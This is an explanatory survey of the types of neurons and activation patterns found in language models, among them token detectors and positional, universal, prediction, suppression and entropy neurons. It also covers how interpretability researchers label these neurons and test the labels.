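# Types of neurons and activation patterns in language models, and their use in interpretability

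## What neurons and activations are, and what a label says about them

A neuron in a language model is one hidden unit in the model's MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which alternate with attention layers. Each neuron outputs a single number, its activation, for every piece of text the model processes. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or roughly 459,000 in total.

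Interpretability researchers, who try to work out how trained models arrive at their outputs, sort these neurons into types. Some neurons respond to one particular word, some lower the probability of a whole set of words, and some matter mainly for text in French. Neurons are attractive to study partly because they are already part of the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) point out in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that the other common tools first need labelled examples or a separately trained dictionary. But not all types describe the same property. "The John neuron" might be a neuron that responds to the name John, or one that makes the model more likely to output it, and a neuron can do one without the other.

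### From text to a prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It begins by looking up a vector (a list of a few thousand numbers) for each token in the input. This vector is the starting point of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update as a plain sum:

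stream after layer *i* = stream after layer *i* − 1 + attention output + MLP output

Each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so what an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer's output cancels it.

Attention moves information between positions in the text, for example from a noun to a pronoun that refers to it. The MLP then works on each position separately. Before each step, the model applies layer normalisation, which rescales the vector taken from the stream to a standard size. A common version, RMSNorm, divides each entry by √(ε + the mean of the squared entries), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

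After the last layer, the model normalises the stream again and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Apart from the normalisation, the step from stream to logits is linear. To help label a neuron, a researcher can therefore multiply the vector it adds to the stream by the unembedding matrix and see which tokens' logits it directly raises or lowers.

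### Plain and gated neurons

Older models such as GPT-2 use what may be called plain neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, give the activation of one such neuron as

activation = σ(w_in·x + b_in)

Here x is the normalised residual stream and w_in is the neuron's vector of input weights. Their dot product, w_in·x, is large and positive when they point the same way, and negative when they point in opposite directions. The bias b_in shifts the threshold for activation. The function σ is nonlinear. The simplest choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth curve with a similar shape.

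The neuron then adds activation × w_out to the residual stream. This w_out is its output vector, and once training ends it never changes. Context decides only how much of it the neuron adds. Summing these contributions over every neuron in the layer, plus a constant bias, gives the whole MLP output:

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

Most recent open models, including Llama, OLMo and Gemma, use gated neurons instead. A gated neuron has two vectors of input weights. In the form that Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe, with biases left out,

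activation = Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x), where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^−z)

Llama and OLMo use this version, SwiGLU. Gemma's version, GeGLU, has GELU in place of Swish.

Suppose the gate value w_gate·x is 2 and the linear value w_in·x is −1.5. Swish(2) is 2 / 1.135, or about 1.76, so the neuron adds about 1.76 × −1.5 = −2.64 times its output vector. If adding that vector raises the logit of "review", the neuron lowers the logit here. If the linear value were +1.5 and the gate value stayed at 2, the neuron would raise the logit by the same amount.

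This is why a gated neuron has a positive and a negative pole, and why some researchers treat each pole as a separate unit. A plain ReLU neuron has only a positive pole, since its activation is never negative.

Swish is slightly negative for negative inputs, never falling below about −0.28, so a negative gate value and a negative linear value together produce a small positive activation. For example, with a gate value of −1 and a linear value of −1.5, the activation is −0.27 × −1.5, or about +0.40. The two values can have four sign combinations. In the two where the gate value is positive, the gate is open and the effect can be large. In the other two, the gate is nearly closed and the effect is usually small. Many studies recorded only the large positive activations, a habit left over from ReLU. Kong and colleagues argue in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* that this was a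 mistake, because models actively use the region where the input to the nonlinearity is negative.

The sign of a neuron's activation is partly a convention. If we flip the signs of both w_in and w_out, the activation changes sign but the neuron has the same effect on the model. So if a neuron "fires negatively on legal text", we can't tell what effect it has without also knowing which way its output vector points.

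Researchers label neurons rather than individual numbers in the residual stream because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes the network's computations more likely to line up with individual neurons. Neuron activations are therefore called a privileged basis. No comparable pressure applies to single coordinates of the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. When Arora and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for the smallest set of components that could handle subject–verb agreement, the sets built from neuron activations were about a hundred times smaller than those built from coordinates of the MLP output.

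### Polysemanticity, superposition and three tools

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated, and monosemantic if it responds to one. Anthropic (2023) describes the standard example, a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) observe that the classification can depend on what the rater counts as one concept, and that inputs that seem unrelated may turn out to share a regularity.

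Superposition is a hypothesis about why polysemantic neurons exist. It proposes that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, and letting the directions overlap slightly. A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. Superposition would produce polysemantic neurons, but they could also arise without it, if a network stored no more concepts than it has neurons but used directions that each span several neurons.

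A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second model that researchers train to undo this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of entries and is trained to reconstruct each vector of activations accurately by combining only a few of them. Researchers hope that each entry corresponds to one concept.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether the text is in French, from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it.

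Researchers usually check whether a model uses a neuron by ablation. They set the activation of a neuron, or of each neuron in a group, to zero or to its average over a dataset, and measure how much worse the model performs. Using zero is simpler but can put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use.

Researchers now disagree about how much superposition there is in current models. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job.

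### What a label can claim

The most familiar labels describe what makes a neuron fire. To get one, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages that activate the neuron most strongly and look for what they have in common. Gurnee and colleagues found a GPT-2 neuron that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. They also compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starting points and found that between 1% and 5% of neurons were universal, meaning that the other models had a close counterpart that fires on the same inputs.

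Other labels describe how a neuron's output vector affects the model's prediction. For example, another neuron in the same study lowers the probability of years (whole numbers between 1700 and 2050).

A label based on a neuron's inputs can differ completely from one based on its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes "John" both when the prompt concerns a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs seem unrelated, and an automated description of when the neuron activates does not contain the name, but the output is the same in both cases. The neuron's activations are negative when its gate is open, so it promotes "John" by adding the reverse of its output vector.

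A label can also describe how a neuron's input and output relate. A neuron might detect a direction in the residual stream and add more of it, which Gerstner and Schütze call enrichment, or detect it and remove some of it, which they call depletion. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) shows why this relation is a separate fact from what the input and output are individually. Shuffling which input vector goes with which output vector in a layer changes what the layer computes, but doesn't change any statistic computed from the input vectors alone or the output vectors alone. In the models they trained, the real pairing stood out from every random re-pairing they tried.

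A label can also describe the group of neurons that a neuron acts with. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that repeatedly influence the same predictions. One group consists of six neurons in six different layers that together promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". The researchers set apart a handful of always-on neurons, which rank among the five most influential in their layer on more than 20% of all prompts, because these would otherwise seem to belong to every group.

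To label neurons by task or language ("arithmetic neuron", "French neuron"), researchers first pick the category and then look for neurons involved in it. Which neurons they find depends heavily on the selection rule. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares several rules for finding language neurons. In the model's first layer, one rule selects 43 neurons and another selects 22, but only one neuron is on both lists.

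Finally, some labels describe a concept and only indirectly the neurons. They give the concept's representation type: whether it is carried by one neuron, a small group, or a pattern spread over many. The "an" rule is carried by a small group of six neurons. The group is quite redundant, since removing any one neuron barely affects the prediction, while removing several at once disrupts it.

One neuron can have several of these labels. The table's two example neurons, written as layer and number, are 28.4737 in OLMo-7B, from Gerstner and Schütze, and 14.11888 in Llama-3.1-8B, one of the six "an" neurons from Shilov and colleagues.

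| What the label is about | What it rests on | Neuron | Its label |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes it fire | Passages with the strongest activations | 28.4737 | Fires where "review" is likely next, such as the line break after an e-book's description |
| What it writes | Output vector multiplied by the unembedding matrix | 28.4737 | Prediction neuron for "review" |
| How the two relate | Angles between input and output weights | 28.4737 | Enrichment neuron |
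| Which neurons it works with | Shared influence on predictions, then ablation | 14.11888 | Member of a group of six |
| Which task it serves | The prompts on which the group passes its tests | 14.11888 | Vowel-initial words after "an" |
| How the concept is spread | Ablating more and more of the group | 14.11888 | One share of a small, redundant group |

One label also doesn't determine a neuron's other labels. Gerstner and Schütze selected six OLMo-7B neurons that each promote or suppress a specific set of tokens, but all six relate their input to their output in different ways.

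### A label is a hypothesis

Each of these labels implies a prediction that researchers can test, and some of the predictions turn out to be wrong. For example, neuron 31.9634, in the last layer of OLMo-7B, has an output vector that closely matches the token "again" and two input vectors that point roughly the opposite way. Because the two input vectors are so similar, the gate and linear values should usually have the same sign, which would make the activation positive. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) tested this on about 20 million tokens of text in *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting gated neurons. In 67.7% of cases, the gate value was positive and the linear value was negative, so the activation was negative.

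The contexts that clearly involved "again", such as the word "once" in "once again", occurred when both values were negative, which happened about 17% of the time. In those contexts, the neuron slightly promotes "again". Its activations there never exceed 1.58, compared with extremes of 3.48 and −5.12 elsewhere, so a list of its strongest activations would have missed them. The label "depletion neuron" correctly describes the neuron's weights, but not what the neuron does in every context.

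A useful label therefore comes with a test that it could fail. To test a description of when a neuron fires, Tigges and colleagues have a second model use it to predict which passages will activate the neuron. To test a claim about a group of neurons, Shilov and colleagues set thresholds in advance for KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another (zero means that they are identical). On a given prompt, zeroing the group must shift the next-token distribution by at least 0.7, and zeroing every neuron in the same layers except the group and the always-on neurons must shift it by at most 0.2. Zeroing those layers' neurons, including the group, must also substantially disrupt the model's predictions, since otherwise a small shift in the second test would be weak evidence that the group matters. The six "an" neurons pass easily, with median shifts of 4.99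 and 0.053 on a random sample of prompts ending in "an". The claim covers only those six layers, however, because the rest of the model keeps running normally.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They want researchers to test each finding against an explicit alternative. For the "an" group, a simple alternative is that removing any six neurons would do similar harm. Shilov and colleagues tested this by zeroing six randomly chosen neurons, which left most predictions nearly unchanged.

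## Labels based on what makes a neuron fire

Researchers can assign the simplest labels using only a record of how each neuron activates on a large body of text, without examining the model's weights or changing anything inside it.

Labeling a neuron by what makes it fire works best when it is clear whether the neuron has fired. This is clear in models that use ReLU, because an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. Most current models have no such clear off state, so some of the best-known results are hard to apply to them.

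### MLP layers as pattern detectors

Geva, Schuster and colleagues proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) that an MLP layer works like a memory. Each neuron's input weights are a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and its output vector is a value that promotes tokens that tend to follow those patterns. In their illustration, one neuron fires on phrases that describe a period of time and end with the word "a", and it promotes "while".

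To test the claim about keys, the researchers sampled 10 neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each of these 160 neurons, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings that activated it most strongly. Graduate students then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the retrieved sentence beginnings. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as ending with the word "substitutes". From layer 10 on, more of them were semantic, such as text about TV shows.

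The evidence about values was more mixed. In layers 1 to 10, the token most promoted by a neuron's output vector almost never matched the token that followed the passage that activated the neuron most strongly. From layer 11, the match rate rose to 3.5%, still low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

These results don't show that each neuron detects one thing. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, and a pattern counted if it appeared in at least three of the 25 passages. Between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer were active on a typical passage, so nearly all of a neuron's activity fell outside the 25 passages a student read.

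### Dead neurons and token detectors in OPT

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) looked at all of a neuron's activity, but recorded only whether it fired, not how strongly. They studied OPT, a family of open models from Meta with between 125 million and 66 billion parameters. Because OPT uses ReLU, they could count a neuron as firing whenever its activation was not zero. They loaded one layer at a time, which let them run even the largest model on a single GPU.

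"Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional" counts a neuron as dead if it never fired in a sample of more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including code, mathematics, legal documents and Wikipedia. In some layers of the 66B OPT model, over 70% of neurons were dead. All the dead neurons were in the first half of the network. Larger models had more dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often.

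Voita and colleagues suggest that this is because early layers deal with shallow patterns, such as individual words. The number of these patterns is limited, so a large model can give many of them their own neuron. A neuron dedicated to one word fires rarely. If the word is rare enough, the neuron may never fire in the sample, so on this account some "dead" neurons are very specialised.

They did find many specialised neurons among the living ones. To qualify as a token detector, a neuron had to pass three steps:

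1. Between one and five tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's firing.
2. Of these, the researchers keep only the tokens on which the neuron fires at least 95% of the time.
3. The tokens they keep must still account for at least 95% of its firing.

Such a neuron fires almost exactly when one of its tokens is present, regardless of the preceding text. The 66B model has 5,351 of them, about 0.2% of its roughly 2.4 million neurons. Most respond to variants of a single word. One neuron in layer 5 fires on "weather" with or without a capital letter or a preceding space, and one in layer 10 fires on "he", "him" and "himself".

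In the smaller models, the number of token detectors rises over the first few layers and then falls. Models with 13 billion parameters or more already have many in the first layer. Each layer of the 66B model detects at most about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers detect more than 10,000, because each mostly covers tokens that earlier layers do not. Voita and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect specific three-token sequences, allowing up to 50 sequences per neuron. Larger models also had more of these neurons, and the number of sequences covered jumped at 30 billion parameters.

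Voita and colleagues then multiplied the token detectors' output vectors by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens the neurons promote and suppress. The "weather" neuron promotes plausible next words such as "patterns" and "conditions", but suppresses "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors in the study have output vectors that point away from the tokens that trigger them. The residual stream starts by representing the current token and has to end up predicting the next one. Voita and colleagues argue that these neurons actively remove the current token, whereas earlier work had assumed that later additions to the stream merely outweigh it.

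I would be somewhat cautious about this reading.

Geva and colleagues had warned that the unembedding matrix may not be the right way to interpret output vectors in early layers, where the token detectors are. A more direct test would be to ablate the detectors and check whether the current token remains easier to decode from the residual stream.

The 350M model is an exception to most of this. It has no dead neurons, and its neurons don't specialise in a few tokens as those of the other models do. Unlike the others, it applies layer normalisation after each attention and MLP step instead of before, and this small implementation detail can apparently determine whether these types of neurons exist.

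### Positional neurons

Some OPT neurons fired only on the first few tokens of a text, regardless of what the text was about. To find other neurons that depend on position, Voita and colleagues calculated the mutual information between position and firing, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other:

I = (1/T) × Σ_p [ f_p log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

Here T is the length of the text (2,048 tokens), f_p is how often the neuron fires at position p, and f is how often it fires overall. A neuron that fires equally often at every position scores 0. One that always fires in the first half of the text and never in the second scores log 2, or about 0.69.

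They counted neurons scoring above 0.05 as positional. This is a fairly low bar: with natural logarithms, a neuron that fires 66% of the time in the first half and 34% in the second would just pass. They therefore also sorted the neurons by how their firing rate changes with position:

- Oscillatory neurons switch on and off repeatedly as the position increases.
- Neurons with both extremes always fire in some ranges and never in others, but don't oscillate. Most of them fire only before or only after a certain point.
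- Neurons with one extreme have a range where they always fire or a range where they never do, but not both.
- The remaining neurons depend on position without reaching either extreme.

Each type has a strong and a weak version, depending on how clean the pattern is. The second layer of the 125M model has ten strong oscillatory neurons. Their ranges are shifted from one another so that together they cover every position without redundancy.

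Oscillatory neurons are the most common positional type in models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, but larger models have none. As models grow from 13 to 66 billion parameters, neurons with only one extreme also replace those with both. Voita and colleagues infer that larger models rely less on exact position.

They also trained their own small models. Oscillatory neurons were present after 300,000 training batches but not after 50,000 or 150,000. A model trained without positional encodings, the vectors that mark each token's position, still developed strong positional neurons but no oscillatory ones.

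Positional neurons don't fit the key-value account because they fire regardless of the text and their output vectors don't seem to promote any meaningful set of tokens.

### What carries over to gated models

SwiGLU is now the most widely used kind of gated MLP, according to *Prox* (2026), which lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that such models have no activations of exactly zero. In *Stochastic activations* (2025), Lomeli, Douze and colleagues trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter gated model with either ReLU or Swish on the gate, and found that 94.8% of gate outputs were zero with ReLU, compared with 0.0002% with Swish. If we applied the OPT rule to the Swish model, practically every neuron would count as firing on every token.

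One way around this is to choose a threshold. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) describes a method that treats near-zero activations as zero, using thresholds set on about 20,000 tokens of text. It can drop 40–50% of activations with little loss of accuracy. But these thresholds are meant to make models faster, and they don't necessarily mark the point at which a neuron has detected something.

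Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, instead counted a neuron as alive if its activation was ever positive. By this rule, 99.9% of neurons in a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and 100% in a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B were alive, but models with random weights also scored 100%. A gated neuron's activation is slightly positive whenever its gate and linear values are both negative, so almost any neuron will eventually count as alive. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether gated models contain useless neurons.

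Lomeli and colleagues found that a large fraction of neurons in their ReLU model had gate weights close to zero (less than a thousandth of the average size). ReLU is flat for negative inputs, so a neuron whose input is always negative receives no training signal and stops learning (a "dead" neuron). When they trained with Swish and switched to ReLU for the last 5% of training, these neurons disappeared. Still, 79.9% of gate outputs were zero, so a model can fire sparsely without having dead neurons.

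This suggests that some of the dead neurons in OPT may be failures of training rather than detectors of very rare words. Their input weights could help distinguish the two, since a neuron that detects a rare word should have weights of a normal size.

The OPT rule still applies exactly to some recent models. Nemotron-H-8B uses the square of ReLU, and *BitSparse* (2026) found that on average 92.7% of the model's activations are zero. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained gated models with ReLU and a penalty on large activations. More than 99% of their activations were zero, with a negligible effect on performance. The maximum number of neurons active on a token was often orders of magnitude above the average. Both studies aimed to save memory or computation. They counted zeros but did not classify neurons, so they don't show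 whether these models have token detectors like OPT's.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that reappear when training starts from different random weights, rather than for neurons of a particular type. They thought such neurons were more likely to be monosemantic.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" compared five versions of GPT2-medium, called a to e, on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in model a, the researchers calculated the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in the other four models. Storing all the activations for two models would have taken 36 petabytes, so they kept running totals instead.

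A high correlation alone doesn't show that a neuron has a counterpart. Two models trained on the same text will hold similar information, and among tens of thousands of candidates some will match fairly well anyway. As a baseline, Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, so that every resulting unit was a random mixture of the layer's neurons. This roughly preserves the information in the layer but removes whatever is special about individual neurons. The excess correlation of neuron *i* is then

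excess(i) = average over models m of [ max_j ρ(i, j) − max_j ρ_rotated(i, j) ]

where ρ is the correlation, and *j* runs over the neurons of model *m* in the first term and over the random mixtures in the second. If a neuron's best matches had an average correlation of 0.8 and the best mixtures averaged 0.2, its excess correlation would be 0.6.

In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) scored above 0.5, the researchers' threshold for calling a neuron universal. They acknowledge that there is no principled threshold. A universal neuron with a close match in one model usually had a close match in all four, and the matches tended to be at a similar depth.

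The share of universal neurons was 4.16% in GPT2-small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M has as many layers and neurons as GPT2-small. The two models differ in their training data and in how they encode position, among other things.

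Universal neurons also differ statistically from other neurons in the same layer. They have large weights and a strongly negative input bias, so they activate rarely. The input to their nonlinearity is usually negative but occasionally very positive, as we would expect if a neuron responded to one specific thing. For other neurons, this input roughly follows a bell curve.

### The families

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests. Each test used a yes-or-no property of a token, such as "contains a digit" or "is a plural noun", and measured how much of the variance in a neuron's activation the property explains. A score of 1 would mean that the neuron has one fixed activation when the property is present and another when it is absent. The most common families were:

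| Family | What the neurons fire on | Where they are most common (counting layers from 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | A particular word or part of a word; a subgroup fires on single letters | Layers 0–1 |
| Previous token | A property of the token before the current one | Layers 4–6 |
| Position | The token's place in the text | Layers 0–2 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms and similar features | Spread throughout |
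| Semantic, including context | A topic or kind of text, such as places in Japan, medical abstracts or text not in English | No location reported |

The unigram and position neurons in GPT-2 resemble those in OPT, even though GPT-2 uses GELU rather than ReLU. For the position neurons, Gurnee and colleagues followed the same mutual-information procedure used for OPT. The resemblance is the best evidence that these types don't depend on activations being exactly zero.

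Unigram neurons are slightly puzzling because the residual stream already begins with a vector that identifies the token. Gurnee and colleagues propose that the neurons add details that this vector lacks. For example, some respond differently to "an" as a whole word than as part of a longer one.

Many universal neurons also have near duplicates within the same model. In GPT2-medium, 105 universal neurons respond to the token that marks the beginning of a text. Very few pairs have nearly identical weights, so the duplicates may differ on rarer inputs, or the model may average several noisy detectors into a more reliable one.

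Activation records can miss neurons of a given type if the text doesn't contain what they respond to. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) used mostly weights, plus a single sample text, to find at least 100 neurons in the first layer of GPT2-Small that respond to the surrounding context. Some of them respond to properties that never occur in the sample. Finding context-sensitive neurons in the first layer also complicates the idea that early layers detect only shallow patterns.

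Gurnee and colleagues used output weights rather than activations to identify further roles, such as suppressing a set of tokens. Their matching approach builds on earlier studies of neurons that different networks share, including work on vision models. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) also looks for these shared neurons, called Rosetta neurons, in language and vision transformers.

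### When universal neurons appear in training

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) applied the same measure to five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training. The study used 5 million tokens of text and compared one pair of models at a time.

| Training steps | Share of neurons with excess correlation above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
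| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At the 0.5 threshold, the share of neurons that were universal at the first checkpoint was 83% of the share at the last. Most universal neurons therefore form in the first quarter of training, but the study can't show when in that quarter because it has no earlier checkpoints. More than 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, and in the last two layers more than 90% were.

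Nandan and colleagues also zeroed the universal neurons and found that the model's predictions changed substantially, with the largest effect in the first layer. They report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons had a minimal effect. Taken literally, this means the model works almost as well without about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. The paper describes the non-universal neurons as a control group but doesn't state how many neurons the group contained. Without that number, the comparison is weak evidence that universal neurons matter more than others.

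### The neurons outside the families

The families describe a small minority of neurons. In GPT2-medium, 97,051 neurons fall below the threshold for universality. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that individual neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of what a network does, and acknowledged that their focus on universal neurons leaves out the vast majority of the network's computation.

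A neuron that isn't universal can still be meaningful. The share of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on the correlation threshold. In the GPT-2 Small study, lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 roughly doubled the number. The measure also requires a single close counterpart, so if one model uses one neuron for a concept and another splits the concept across three, the correlation may be too low to count. Gated models add another difficulty, because two models could learn the same functions but pair them differently on the positive and negative poles of their neurons.

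Random samples are a better guide to most neurons than families chosen for their clear patterns, but the two samples here gave very different results. In Geva and colleagues' study, students found a pattern for all 160 neurons. Ye and colleagues drew 50 neurons at random from a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and one of the researchers read the ten passages that activated each neuron most strongly. Six neurons responded to surface patterns such as a particular word, and eight responded to broader concepts. The annotator could not identify what the other 36 responded to.

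The two studies used different models and different standards. The students needed only three similar passages out of 25, while Ye and colleagues' annotator required a clear pattern overall. Neurons were not unusually hard to interpret by the stricter standard, since the same annotator found 35 of 50 entries from a sparse autoencoder uninterpretable. Both samples also included only the strongest activations, and in Gemma only positive ones, so a neuron with a clear function when its activation is negative could easily have been among the 36 judged uninterpretable.

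## Labels based on what a neuron adds to the prediction

A neuron may affect the model's prediction in a recognisable way even when the passages that activate it most strongly have nothing obvious in common. Researchers can look for this effect by multiplying the neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives one score for each token in the vocabulary.

A score becomes a change in the token's logit once we include how active the neuron is and how much the final normalisation shrinks the residual stream:

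change in the logit of token *v* = activation × (u_v·w_out) / s

Here u_v is the token's vector in the unembedding matrix, w_out is the neuron's output vector, and s is the size of the final stream, which normalisation divides the stream by. Suppose the score u_v·w_out for "1970" is −6, the activation is 2 and s is 8. The logit of "1970" then falls by 1.5, which makes it about 4.5 times less likely relative to a token whose logit the neuron doesn't change. Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities, so Gurnee and colleagues first subtract the average unembedding vector from each token's vector. The scores then measure only how much the neuron raises or lowers each token's logit relative to the average.

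This calculation covers only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. It leaves out that the neuron's output can also change s and what later layers compute. Some types of neurons affect the prediction mostly in these indirect ways.

### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

The GPT-2 neuron that lowers the probability of years from 1700 to 2050 is a suppression neuron because it lowers those tokens and leaves most others roughly unchanged. A neuron in GPT2-medium that raises the logits of the same numbers is a prediction neuron. Partition neurons affect nearly every token. One raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers the logits of tokens that don't, so it affects whether the model starts a new word or continues the current one.

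GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, too many to check by eye for every neuron, so Gurnee and colleagues sorted neurons by the shape of their scores. Variance measures how widely the scores spread. Skew is positive if the extreme scores are mostly high and negative if they are mostly low. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from a few extreme scores, and a bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Here are the values for three invented neurons and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens:

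| Type | Scores | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 for 350 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.007 | +11.8 | 141 |
| Suppression | −1 for 350 tokens, 0 for the rest | 0.007 | −11.8 | 141 |
| Partition | +1 for half the tokens, −1 for the other half | 1 | 0 | 1 |

High kurtosis identifies prediction and suppression neurons, and the sign of the skew distinguishes the two. Variance identifies partition neurons. These statistics can show that a neuron acts on a small set of tokens, but not whether the set is meaningful. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues reused their automatic tests on the token scores instead of the activations. Nearly all the universal neurons in the later layers were one of the three types.

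In all five GPT2-medium models, prediction neurons become steadily more common from about halfway through the layers, then the balance shifts suddenly towards suppression neurons at the very end. This pattern might be an artifact of GPT-2 using the same matrix to look up its input tokens and to score its output tokens. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with between 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and the results were largely the same.

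Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token is one of those they suppress. The year neuron, for example, is most active when the next token is a year, which is when lowering the probability of years makes the prediction worse. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. GPT-2 has many prediction neurons and many suppression neurons for the same kinds of token, and together they could give a better-calibrated estimate than any one of them. This explanation fits the firing pattern, but the year neuron's label is based on its weights. Only an ablation could show whether the model's predictions of years get worse without it.

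To choose between the labels for a gated neuron, researchers need to know not only the skew of the scores but also which sign the activation usually has, and in which contexts, because positive and negative activations have opposite effects.

### Entropy neurons

Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them presumably helps the model enough to offset the penalty. Gurnee and colleagues inspected the GPT2-medium neurons with the largest weights. Most were relatively uninteresting, but neuron 23.945, which had the 15th largest weights, had the lowest variance in its token scores of any neuron in the model. It is in the last layer, where a neuron can affect only the logits, yet it seemed to have almost no effect on them.

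They called it an entropy neuron. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. It equals −Σ p log p, summed over all tokens, and is zero if one token has all the probability. The neuron appears to raise entropy in five steps:

1. Its output weights are large, so it adds a long vector to the residual stream when it is active.
2. That vector lies almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix nearly ignores, so it has little direct effect on any logit.
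3. It still makes the stream as a whole longer.
4. The final normalisation divides the stream by its size, so everything else in the stream shrinks.
5. All the logits move closer together. Their order stays the same, but the probabilities become more even.

For example, take a vocabulary of three tokens and suppose the neuron doubles the size of the stream, which halves the logits:

| | Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Loss if the first token is correct | Loss if the third is correct |
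|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7%, 11.7%, 1.6% | 0.44 | 0.14 | 4.14 |
| After | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5%, 24.5%, 9.0% | 0.83 | 0.41 | 2.41 |

The first token remains the model's top choice. The model loses a little if that choice is right and saves a lot if it is badly wrong. (Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token.)

This also explains why the weights have to be large. A vector at right angles to the stream increases the stream's length according to Pythagoras' theorem, so doubling that length takes a vector about 1.7 times as long as the stream. Even shrinking the logits by a tenth takes a vector about half as long as the stream.

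To test the idea, Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values and compared the effects with those of 20 random neurons from the last two layers. At high values, the size of the residual stream rose dramatically and entropy increased, while the rank of the correct token mostly stayed the same. Neuron 22.2882, whose output vector points in nearly the opposite direction, shrank the stream and made predictions sharper. But forcing an activation to a high value doesn't show what the neuron does on ordinary text, and in some cases raising the activation lowered entropy.

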